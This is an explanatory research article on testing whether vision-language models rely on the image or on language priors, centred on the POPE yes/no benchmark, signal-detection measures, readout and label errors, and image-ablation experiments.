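# Testing whether vision-language models use the image: self-reports, yes/no probes and benchmark shortcuts

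## What it means to say that a model sees an image

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read documents and charts, and answer questions about what a camera has recorded. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The models also describe images in their own words. The scores and descriptions are not enough to determine whether a model used the image. For example, a model can answer a question about a photograph correctly because the answer was easy to guess from the question.

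In this research, saying that a model "sees" an image means only that information in the image affected what the model wrote. It does not imply conscious experience. This definition covers several different claims, which are easier to tell apart if you know how an image gets into a language model.

### How an image becomes part of an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image must also be turned into vectors. In the usual design, described in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a vision encoder cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. The encoder's layers then mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of white enamel can also encode that the patch is part of a tall box with a handle. The resulting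 vectors are called visual tokens. At that patch size, a photograph 768 pixels on each side gives 48 × 48 = 2,304 of them.

The language model cannot use the encoder's vectors directly. One common solution is a projector, a small network that converts them into a form the language model can use. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), a two-layer projector compresses each 2 × 2 block of vectors into a single visual token (which would leave 576 for the photograph above), and the language model reads these tokens in one sequence with the question. Meta's Llama 3 uses cross-attention instead. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes extra layers, added after every fourth self-attention layer of the language model, through which the text positions take in information from the visual tokens. A few recent models have no encoder. The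 12-billion-parameter model in the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) feeds raw 48-pixel patches to the language model through a single matrix multiplication.

From there the model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image *I*, the question *Q* and the words it has already written:

p(next token | *I*, *Q*, words so far)

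The model picks a token, adds it to the input and repeats. For a question like "Is there a refrigerator?", the first step nearly always settles the answer, because the first word is usually "Yes" or "No". If the model goes on to mention "a white refrigerator next to the window", it computes those words with its own "Yes" already in the input. The description can therefore fit the answer without having led to it. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they still compute each word of that reasoning from the image, the question and the earlier text.

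### Why text can be enough

This design does not determine how much the image must affect the answer. Shin (2026) points out in *BTS* that the language model inside is complete. A researcher can therefore delete the visual tokens and run the same network on the same question. The output gives an estimate of the model's language prior, which is what it would predict from text and training statistics before using the image. Shin's example is a plate with a knife. If "fork" usually comes next in such a sentence, the model may write "fork" whether or not the picture contains one.

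These priors are rich. Most vision-language models begin as text-only models, and *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), drawing on more than 100 controlled experiments, found that training on text alone gives a language model a good deal of knowledge about the visual world. For example, a model can learn that kitchens have refrigerators without ever processing a picture.

Later training on images does not necessarily make a model rely less on the prior. The usual objective is to predict the text that goes with an image, and a model can get better at this without using the image. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained a 323-million-parameter model without a vision encoder and scored its predictions of text about document images, once with the real image and once with a plain gray one. The prediction error fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats (a logarithmic unit) between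 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens. Yet replacing the real image with the gray one never raised the error by more than 0.11 nats, so almost all of the improvement came from predicting language better. The same model did learn to use the documents when it was given a pretrained vision encoder, but a falling prediction error alone is poor evidence that a model has learned to use images.

The same problem affects test scores, and comparing three numbers helps to expose it. Sighted accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly when given the correct image. Blind accuracy is its score on the same questions without the image. The chance level is the expected score from random guessing, such as 50 percent with two options and 25 percent with four. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, reported all three for an unusually clean case.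 They left GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, unchanged and connected it to a vision encoder by training only a projector with 50 million parameters.

| Benchmark | Chance level (%) | Blind accuracy (%) | Sighted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| BLINK, single-image tasks | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 |
| BLINK, multi-image tasks | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |

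MMMU consists of college-level questions with figures, and MMMU-Pro is a harder version. The images added about 8 points to reach the 71.4, but a reader who compared that score only with chance could credit the system with 45 points of visual understanding. BLINK tests perception more directly, with tasks such as judging which of two points is nearer. The blind score on BLINK is no better than guessing, so the 9-point gain on single images is hard to explain without the images.

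The gap can also be large. On the 960 questions of *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4 percent with the image and 54.3 percent without it. A high score without the image shows that text was enough to answer many of the questions, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on text alone when it had the image.

### Four claims about one kitchen

Suppose someone gives a model a photograph of a kitchen with a refrigerator at the left edge and asks, "Is there a refrigerator?" The model answers "Yes". Saying that the model saw the refrigerator could mean that the answer is correct, that it depends on the image, that it depends on the relevant part of the image, or that the model correctly reports what it saw and the basis for its answer. People often confuse these claims, and evidence for one can be nearly useless as evidence for another.

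**The answer is correct.** This is easy to check but proves little. With two options the chance level is 50 percent, and a model that always answers yes can beat that without any perception if the object is common enough. For *Statistics of high-level scene context* (2013), Greene and three other observers labelled the objects in 3,499 photographs of 16 kinds of scene. Cabinets appeared in 96 percent of the kitchens, so a model that always answered yes about cabinets in those photographs would have scored 96 percent. Refrigerators are among the first things people think of when they imagine a kitchen, but they were not among the ten most frequent objects in the kitchen photographs. The tenth, a bowl, was in 54 percent, so always answering yes about refrigerators would have been right at most 54 percent of the time. Most kitchens may well have a refrigerator, but a photograph often shows only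 part of the room.

Answering "It's a kitchen, so yes" when asked whether a photograph shows a refrigerator is a shortcut. It relies on a cue that yields the correct answer without the ability the test should measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Here the harder condition is a photograph of a kitchen with no refrigerator.

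**The answer depends on the image.** This means that a different image, or none, would have changed the model's output. The question in the example never mentions a kitchen, so without the photograph the model has only the word "refrigerator" and the form of the question to go on. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80 without the photograph and 0.97 with it (both numbers are invented), the answer stays the same, but the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" rise from about 1.4 to 3.5. Someone who compared only the answers would wrongly conclude that the image had no effect. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence that the model ignored the image than it seems.

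A model can also depend on the image to varying degrees. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) studies eleven open models in cases where the image contradicts a model's prior expectation. Whether the answer followed the image or the expectation depended on how clear the image was and how strong the expectation was, and blurring the image made the models rely on it less. For example, a model might correctly answer "No" when asked whether a sharp photograph of a kitchen shows a refrigerator, but become more likely to answer "Yes" as the photograph gets blurrier.

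**Visual grounding means that an answer depends on the part of the image the question is about.** A model asked whether a photo shows a refrigerator might recognize a kitchen from the cabinets, counter and sink, and guess "Yes." That answer uses the image but doesn't depend on the refrigerator. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, distinguish grounding from localization, the ability to point to the right region on request. A model that can draw a box around the refrigerator might still base its "Yes" on the cabinets.

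In a test from *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023), an answer is well grounded if it stays the same when the model receives only the relevant objects and changes when the model receives only the irrelevant ones. Reich and Schultz used this test to sort answers by grounding and correctness. On one dataset, LXMERT, a model from an earlier generation, answered 70 percent of questions correctly, but its answers were both correct and well grounded on only 20 percent of all questions. On another 4 percent, its answers were well grounded but wrong, so good grounding does not guarantee a correct answer. The test is strict, though. A model that answers "Yes" by default to a question about a refrigerator will still say "Yes" when it receives everything except the refrigerator, and so it will fail, even if the refrigerator raised its confidence in the full photograph.

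Newer models show a similar split. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that accuracy on yes/no object questions fell close to chance when they removed the image, so the models did depend on it. But when they blacked out only the pixels of the object in question, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered yes 90 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the original photographs. Some of those answers may be legitimate, since a black silhouette keeps the object's shape. When they covered a whole rectangle around the object, the model still answered yes 74 percent of the time, even though the object was completely hidden.

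Grounding is harder to define when the right answer is "No". If a photograph doesn't contain a refrigerator, no particular region shows its absence, so more or less the whole photograph is relevant.

Saying that a model sees an image can mean that it correctly reports what it saw and how it knows. A self-report is any statement by a model about what it sees, whether it has an image, whether it looked, or where its information came from. "I can see a white refrigerator on the left" is a self-report, and so is a bare "Yes" when a user asks whether a photograph shows a refrigerator. Most users will assume the model found this out by processing the photograph. Scoring answers to yes/no questions therefore means scoring self-reports, but it checks only whether the answers match the labels, not where the model got them.

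"I can see a white refrigerator" may be true in every detail about the refrigerator and still be misleading, if the model inferred the refrigerator from the cabinets and added "white" because refrigerators often are. Research on introspection in language models offers a standard for such reports. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a model's description of its internal state to be accurate and to depend causally on that state. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training data included that sentence meets only the first requirement. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) also requires a causal connection for genuine introspection. "I see X" can fail the causal requirement. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) showed this by planting concepts in a model's internal activity, which the model then sometimes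 reported as visible.

A model can also contain the information needed for a correct report and still report incorrectly. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) used the internal activity of nine open models to tell, almost without error, whether an image was real or solid black. Yet some of those models usually answered as if the black image had shown them something.

### Context is not always a fault

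People constantly rely on context, so it would be unfair to count every use of it against a model. In *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021) briefly showed people objects pasted onto scenes, and people named the objects more accurately when they fitted the scene. The difference seems to have come from interference by the wrong scene, which clearly reduced accuracy compared with a meaningless scrambled background. The experiment gave no sign that the right scene helped, although an earlier study from the same group had found both effects. Research on people has also faced a version of the measurement problem. Critics objected that early experiments ignored response bias, because people may be more willing to say that a fire hydrant was there when the scene is a street, whether or not they saw it any better.

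If a blurry white shape stands between two kitchen counters, calling it a refrigerator is good perception. Context becomes a problem when it replaces evidence that the photograph could have supplied, or when the model presents a guess from context as something it saw. This matters little for a rough caption, but someone who wants to know whether a particular kitchen has a refrigerator learns almost nothing from a model that answers yes for kitchens in general.

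### Which checks bear on which claim

Comparing answers with labels tests correctness, and the result is more informative when corrected for guessing and for a habit of answering yes. To test whether answers depend on the image, a tester has to withhold it or swap in another one, ideally recording the model's probabilities as well as its answers. Testing grounding requires a more local change, such as removing the refrigerator and leaving the rest of the kitchen alone. Self-reports are the hardest to test, because the tester needs to know where the model's information came from as well as what the image shows. In practice, this means controlling the source, for example by supplying no image or by planting an idea through some other channel, and then checking whether the model's account of how it knows changes to match.

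## Scoring yes/no questions about objects

Of these checks, comparing answers with labels takes the least work. For objects, researchers usually do it with POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Before POPE, researchers usually had a model caption an image and counted the objects in the caption that weren't in the image. That count depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA, an early open model, for a short caption, 10.5 percent of the objects it mentioned were absent from the image, compared with 18.8 percent when they asked for a brief description. POPE instead asks about one object at a time, so researchers only have to score a yes or a no.

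### How POPE chooses its questions

The images come from COCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators labelled every object belonging to any of 80 categories. Li and colleagues drew 500 images at random from those with more than three labelled objects. For each image they wrote six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three questions name objects that the labels list, so the correct answer is yes. The other three name objects that the labels don't list, so the correct answer is no. The benchmark comes in three versions, which pick the absent objects differently:

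- **Random:** any three of the absent categories.
- **Popular:** the three absent categories that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
- **Adversarial:** the three absent categories that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph.

Each version has 3,000 questions, 1,500 of each kind, and the yes questions are the same in all of them.

Which shortcuts work depends on how the absent objects are chosen. A model that ignored the photographs could probably beat chance on the random version, because the objects in photographs tend to be common ones, such as people and chairs, while a randomly chosen absent object may well be rarer, such as a toaster. The popular version removes that advantage by using absent objects that are common too. The adversarial version targets guesses from context, so a photograph of a kitchen with no refrigerator in view is likely to be paired with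 a question about a refrigerator.

### A model that always says yes

If the object is present, "yes" is a hit and "no" is a miss. If the object is absent, "yes" is a false alarm and "no" is a correct rejection. POPE's measures combine the counts of these outcomes:

- Accuracy = (hits + correct rejections) / all questions
- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms), the share of yes answers that are right
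- Recall = hits / (hits + misses), the share of present objects that the model affirms
- F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- Yes-rate = (hits + false alarms) / all questions

Li and colleagues made F1 their main measure and gave the yes-rate for reference. These were their first results on the adversarial version:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Yes-rate (%) |
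|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.7 | 66.8 | 98.7 |
| LLaVA | 50.8 | 67.0 | 99.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.6 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 74.4 | 78.5 | 69.0 |

MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question. That gives it 1,500 hits, 1,500 false alarms and no misses, so its accuracy is 50 percent and its F1 is 3,000 / 4,500, or 66.7 percent. A model that always said no would have the same accuracy and an F1 of zero. A model that says yes at random to a share *y* of the questions gets an F1 of 2*y* / (2*y* + 1). Its F1 therefore rises as it says yes more often, even though its answers don't depend on the image.

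This also undermines one of the arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA the POPE questions in four wordings to show that POPE depends less on wording than caption counts do. F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 percent. But a model that says yes to nearly everything will score about 66.7 percent in any wording, so this result was almost inevitable.

The low accuracies are also misleading. LLaVA answered no to only 27 of the 3,000 adversarial questions, but 25 of those 27 answers were right. It had some ability to tell absent objects from present ones, but this barely showed in its accuracy because it answered yes to almost every question.

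### Separating sensitivity from the habit of saying yes

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, measures a model's ability to tell present objects from absent ones separately from its tendency to answer yes or no. It assumes that each question produces internal evidence that the object is present, and that the model answers yes when this evidence exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve for present objects, and a bell curve of the same width but centered at a lower value for absent objects. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centers. A negative c means the model leans toward yes, and a positive c means it leans toward no.

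Both come from the hit rate *H* (the same thing as recall) and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of absent objects that the model affirms:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the model answers yes equally often whether or not the object is there. If c is 0, a d′ of 1, 2 or 3 corresponds to an accuracy of 69, 84 or 93 percent on a balanced test.

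Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, used these formulas to score 18 open models on whether two photographs show the same individual animal. Because z is infinite for rates of 0 and 1, they first applied a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to each total number of questions. With the same correction, LLaVA's first adversarial result on POPE gives a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about −2.5, and MiniGPT-4's gives about 1.0 and −0.5. The estimate for LLaVA is rough because it rests on two misses, but the models may have been about equally good at telling present from absent objects, despite accuracies of 51 and 67 percent. Li and colleagues' own results on open-ended questions from the GQA benchmark are consistent with this, since LLaVA answered 47.6 percent correctly and MiniGPT-4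 42.2 percent.

The two measures disagree for newer models too. In the animal test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was less accurate than Molmo2-8B (55.9 against 57.8 percent) but had the higher average d′ (0.66 against 0.49). Similar accuracies can also hide very different errors. Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Another Text Benchmark*, asked models whether a particular frame had appeared in a video. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 58 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 60 percent, but Gemini's rate of correct rejections was 30 percentage points lower. (The test used only 20 source videos.)

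*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model can hallucinate because it can't discriminate or because it asserts things too readily. Moving the threshold helps only with the second problem.

The theory was made for people, so it may not suit language models. If it does, changing a model's willingness to say yes should shift the criterion, c, but not d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on text by telling language models that either 20 or 80 percent of the passages were AI-written, then having them judge the passages. In the 14 comparisons where the models didn't give almost the same answer to everything, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while d′ did so in only 3. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and can't be assumed to stay the same when the wording changes.

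Neither number shows what evidence the model used. A model that recognized kitchens and guessed their contents would get a positive d′ on POPE's random version, because its answers would correlate with the labels.

### Why the yes-rate changes from test to test

A model's yes-rate depends a good deal on the questions, though researchers often call a high one "yes-bias", as if it were a fixed trait of the model. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) reported accuracy and yes-rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later LLaVA that is still a standard test subject. Because half of POPE's correct answers are yes, the hit rate is *H* = yes-rate + accuracy − 0.5 and the false-alarm rate is *F* = yes-rate − accuracy + 0.5.

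| POPE version | Accuracy (%) | Yes-rate (%) | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.4 | 49.7 | 90.1 | 9.3 | 2.61 | +0.02 |
| Popular | 88.0 | 52.1 | 90.1 | 14.1 | 2.36 | −0.11 |
| Adversarial | 82.2 | 57.9 | 90.1 | 25.7 | 1.94 | −0.32 |

The criterion c becomes negative on the adversarial version because the absent objects are easier to mistake for present ones. It is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, and that midpoint shifts when the curve for absent objects moves closer to the curve for present ones. The model's threshold for saying yes may not have moved at all, since the questions about present objects are the same throughout and the hit rate barely changes. Values of c are therefore safest to compare on the same questions. Rayeed and colleagues found that c was negative for 17 of their 18 models and became more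 negative on harder pairs. They describe this as models saying yes more often as the task gets harder, but the thresholds may not have moved there either.

How often a model answers yes also depends on the kind of question. *H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) extended POPE to colors, materials and shapes. When the wrong options were chosen at random, mPLUG-Owl answered yes to 93 percent of questions about objects but 45 percent of those about attributes. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 55 and 37 percent. Chan and colleagues found a similar gap between benchmarks. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes 95 percent of the time on Winoground, where models judge whether a caption fits an image and another caption has the same words in a different order. It answered yes 42 percent of the time on MME, a broad test where half the correct answers are yes.

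Some yes answers may come from recognizing a familiar picture. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) describes models that kept saying an optical illusion held after researchers had altered the image to break it. The proposed cause is that training data contain far more intact illusions than broken ones. If so, a language prior about illusions could explain these answers without a general bias toward "yes".

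### One set of answers, two scores

All these measures assume that the evaluator knows what the model answered. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that this can go wrong. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on all three versions of POPE and read its answers in two ways. The model's output was identical in both cases. On the adversarial version, with 1,500 questions of each kind, the results were:

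| | Correct readout | Faulty readout |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1,174 | 1,438 |
| Misses | 326 | 62 |
| False alarms | 182 | 842 |
| Correct rejections | 1,318 | 658 |
| Yes-rate (%) | 45.2 | 76.0 |
| Accuracy (%) | 83.1 | 69.9 |
| F1 (%) | 82.2 | 76.1 |
| d′ | 1.95 | 1.58 |
| c | +0.19 | −0.94 |

For the correct readout, dividing the hits and false alarms by 1,500 gives *H* = 0.783 and *F* = 0.121. Their z values are 0.78 and −1.17. The difference between the z values, d′, is 1.95, and minus half their sum is 0.19. For the faulty readout, *H* is 0.959 and *F* is 0.561, with z values of 1.74 and 0.15.

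The error arises because LLaVA-1.5's tokenizer has separate entries for a word with and without a leading space, and for its capitalized and lower-case forms. The prompt ends with a label that opens the model's turn, so the model's answer begins with a space. On all 9,000 questions, its highest-scoring token was either "Yes" or "No" with a leading space (tokens 3869 and 1939). The faulty readout instead compared the scores of lower-case "yes" and "no" without a space (tokens 3582 and 1217), which the model never produced, and took the higher. The correct readout considers four forms of each word and compares the highest score for "yes" with the highest score for "no".

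The model answered "No" to 1,644 of the adversarial questions. The faulty readout turned 924 of those answers into yes, which changed 660 correct rejections into false alarms and 264 misses into hits. It never turned a yes into a no. The readout flipped 81 percent of the misses but only 50 percent of the correct rejections, so the scores of the unused tokens carried some information about the right answer, which is why d′ dropped to 1.58 and not to zero. Accuracy fell by 13 points and F1 by only 6, because F1 rises with the extra hits and doesn't directly count correct rejections.

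Copying token numbers from one model to another is worse still. Jayakumar and Thilak tried this with LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, which has a different vocabulary. On the adversarial version, the two token numbers from the faulty readout gave an F1 of 66.7 percent, the eight that had worked for LLaVA-1.5 gave 0, and those looked up in the model's own tokenizer gave 85.2 percent. Searching the written answer for "yes" or "no" usually works, but it gave InstructBLIP 66.7 percent, the score for always answering yes, because the text the evaluation program recovered didn't begin with the answer.

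It isn't clear how much of the literature this affects. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that claim to reduce hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B. None states its readout, and five report adversarial gains smaller than the 6.1 points that the readout alone can produce. The papers' starting scores for the model range from 73.5 to 82.1. But the papers may have used a correct readout, and other differences, such as the prompt or numerical precision, could explain the range.

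Accuracy and F1 can rank two sound evaluations of the same model differently. On the adversarial version, Chan and colleagues report lower accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B than Jayakumar and Thilak do (82.2 against 83.1 percent), but the F1 calculated from their figures is higher (83.5 against 82.2). Sensitivity is almost the same, at 1.94 and 1.95, but the model leaned toward yes in Chan and colleagues' setup and toward no in Jayakumar and Thilak's.

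### Improvements that mostly move the threshold

If a model is biased toward answering no, making it say yes more often can raise its score without improving its perception. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that this explains much of the success of contrastive decoding. Contrastive decoding methods run the model a second time on a degraded input, such as a noisy image, and subtract the second run's token scores from the first's. This is meant to cancel whatever the model would have said without good visual evidence.

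On the random version of POPE, one contrastive decoding method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 percent and its yes-rate from 39.2 to 46.4 percent. The hit and false-alarm rates implied by these figures give a d′ of about 2.7 before and 2.5 after, so there is no sign of better discrimination. On an adversarial test with GQA images, where the model already leaned toward yes, the same method lowered accuracy from 80.9 to 78.0 percent, while d′ stayed between 1.7 and 1.8. Yin and colleagues added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, which is not a remedy for hallucination, and got gains comparable to those of contrastive decoding. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) states that a real remedy must suppress "Yes" where it is a hallucination and leave true yes answers intact.

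Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions whose wrong options differ only slightly from the right one. On a smaller POPE sample, accuracy rose by 2.6 points on the random version, which alone would have suggested an improvement, but fell by 4.8 points on the adversarial one. The yes-rate on the adversarial version rose from 43 to 62 percent.

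Some gains remain under this kind of analysis. *CAST* (2026) presents a method that uses captions to steer a model's attention and gives full counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the popular version. False alarms fell from 274 to 120, hits fell from 1,360 to 1,277, and accuracy rose from 86.2 to 88.6 percent. The criterion moved from −0.21 to +0.18, so much of the drop in false alarms came from the model saying yes less often. But d′ also rose, from 2.23 to 2.45, and slightly more on the random version, so some of the improvement looks real.

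Small differences in d′ should still be interpreted with caution. If the bell curves for present and absent objects have different widths, moving the threshold changes the calculated d′ even when the model discriminates as well as before. The problem is worst when the hit rate or false-alarm rate is close to 0 or 1.

### When the labels are wrong

Every score so far was computed as if COCO's labels were correct. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine all 500 images and agree on a label for each question. They found that 9.3 percent of the yes labels were wrong and 13.8 percent were ambiguous, compared with 1.7 percent and 4.3 percent of the no labels. For example, annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The wrong no labels mostly came from objects that are easy to miss, such as people in the background. A typical ambiguous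 case is whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

A model that correctly said there was no motorcycle therefore had its answer scored as a miss, while a model that said yes to everything plausible was credited with a hit. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. InternVL2.5-26B fell from 1st to 10th in average F1 over the three versions, and InternVL2.5-78B, which says yes much less often, rose from 12th to 2nd. The 78B model's misses fell from an average of 254 per version to 78. On the random version, false alarms nearly doubled for most models, because many yes answers that had counted as hits were wrong.

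The new ranking still mixes sensitivity with bias toward answering yes. On the corrected adversarial version, InternVL2.5-26B has an F1 of 87.7 percent and InternVL2.5-78B has 93.1 percent, but d′ works out to about 3.1 for both. The criterion is −0.75 for the smaller model and +0.04 for the larger one, so the 5-point gap seems to reflect different thresholds for answering yes. The gap matters to anyone who will use the models as they are, but it is weak evidence that the larger model perceives more.

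Many models now get over 90 percent of both kinds of question right, even with corrected labels. At that level, errors in the original labels are about as common as the models' own mistakes, so a difference of a point or two on the original POPE means very little.

### Does agreement with captions show that the answers are real?

A yes or no might not reflect what a model perceives, so Li and colleagues compared the answers with the same models' captions. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects it had answered no about, and MiniGPT-4's mentioned 5 of 1,445. InstructBLIP answered yes about all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 answered yes about 961 of 1,034.

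These counts show that the model's yes/no answers are related to at least some of what it writes elsewhere, but not that the answers are grounded in the image. A caption and a yes/no answer are both self-reports from the same network, with the same language prior. A model that infers a refrigerator from the cabinets and the sink may mention one in its caption and also say yes when asked about it. The two reports would then agree, even though neither depended on the refrigerator.

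The check is also easy to pass. A model that always says yes passes because it never rejects an object its captions mention. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing two models with a fairly balanced mix of yes and no answers. Short captions also make the check easier to pass. InstructBLIP's captions averaged about eight words in the earlier caption tests, so they left out most objects whether or not the model had detected them. The absence of all 1,303 rejected objects from its captions is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than it seems.

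We can learn more when a model's captions and yes/no answers disagree than when they agree. MiniGPT-4 answered no about 5 objects that its captions mentioned, so at least one of the two reports was wrong each time. It would also help to know how often the captions mentioned objects that the model wrongly said were present, but the published counts don't separate true yes answers from false ones. Captions and yes/no answers can also differ when researchers plant a concept in a model's internal activity, so agreement isn't guaranteed. A better test of grounding is to remove the object from the photograph and ask again.

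### What to report beside accuracy

The most useful addition is the four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives) for each version of the benchmark. Anyone can calculate precision, recall, F1, yes-rate, d′ and c from them, and they take up less space than most results tables. An average over the random, popular and adversarial versions can hide a gain on one and a loss on another. Any reported d′ or c should have a confidence interval and a note of any correction for rates of 0 or 1.

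Saving the model's log-odds of "Yes" over "No" for every question is better still. An evaluator can then vary the threshold afterwards and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every setting. The area under that curve measures discrimination without assuming bell curves of equal width. It would also have shown how well, if at all, LLaVA could distinguish present objects from absent ones when it gave its 2,973 yes answers.

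A report of yes/no results should give the exact prompt, the numerical precision, the label version and how the evaluator read the answers. Jayakumar and Thilak recommend logging the token that the model generated for each question, which makes errors in reading the answers easy to find. The decoding method also affects the score. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "No" a probability of 91.2 percent for an absent cell phone. The model always gets this question right if the evaluator takes the most likely token, but gets it wrong about one time in eleven if the evaluator samples from the probabilities. Some of the reported gains from contrastive decoding came from an extra rule that in effect switched off this sampling.

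For tests made of matched pairs of questions, where one answer is yes and the other no, the share of pairs with both answers right is a good guard against a model that always gives the same answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on Winoground was 53.4 percent, but it got both answers right in only 7.4 percent of the pairs. Anyone who claims that a new method reduces hallucination should compare it with a prompt that simply asks for more yes answers if the method raises the yes-rate, or more no answers if the method lowers it.

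## Altering the image to see whether the answer follows

A tester can change the photograph and ask the same question again to find out whether a model's correct "Yes" about a refrigerator came from the refrigerator or from the cabinets around it.

Lan and colleagues ran a broad set of these experiments on seven open models. Their main test was a sample of 300 POPE questions, 149 of them about objects that were present. They altered the input in six ways, from coarse to fine:

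| Change | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping visual tokens at random | A share of the vectors that reach the language model | Some tokens from nearly every object |
| Blackening part of the picture | Everything in that part | Everything else, at full sharpness |
| Mixing in random noise | Fine detail everywhere | Large shapes and the kind of scene |
| Blackening the object's pixels | Its color, texture and inner detail | Its silhouette and the whole scene |
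| Blackening the box around the object | The object and its outline | The scene, and a sign that something that size is hidden |
| Replacing the object with another | The object | The scene, and any traces of the editing |

Only the last change produces a photograph for which the right answer is clearly different.

### Dropping tokens and covering most of the picture

In the coarsest test, Lan and colleagues deleted 25, 50 or 75 percent of the visual tokens just before they reached the language model. With 75 percent deleted, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3 points of accuracy on POPE. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B scored slightly higher with 25 percent deleted than with none deleted. The paper's heading for this result, "Vision is not Needed", is much stronger than the evidence supports.

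One reason is redundancy. Suppose a refrigerator covers 12 tokens. Deleting 75 percent of all tokens at random leaves three of them on average, and removes all 12 with a probability of 0.75¹², or about 3 percent. It matters a great deal which tokens go, as Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, showed by asking models to list the objects in a photograph. When they replaced a random 8 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens with an average token, the share of target objects it named fell from 58.1 to 56.6 percent. When they replaced the tokens on the object, also about 8 percent, it fell to 19.4 percent. Replacing 48 percent at random cost only 3.3 points. A model can therefore depend heavily on an object's tokens and still do well when most tokens are missing. (These photographs were selected: the models had named the object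 in the original but not after software had painted it out. The experiment doesn't show how common such dependence is.)

Because the encoder mixes information between patches, a token next to the refrigerator may also carry information about it. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found good evidence of this in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They used only photographs in which the model stopped identifying an object once noise covered its pixels. Yet when they left the pixels alone and replaced the object's tokens after the encoder, only 15 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's correct yes answers changed to no. Replacing the adjacent tokens too raised this to 51 percent, and replacing a second ring as well raised it to 64 percent.

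When the tester changes the picture itself, the encoder never receives the missing part, so mixing can't explain the results. Lan and colleagues blackened the top half and the bottom-left quarter of each photograph, and accuracy on POPE fell from 94–98 percent to 76–81 percent. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, and "No" is still the right answer to those when part of the photograph is covered, which helps explain why accuracy stayed that high with only a quarter visible.

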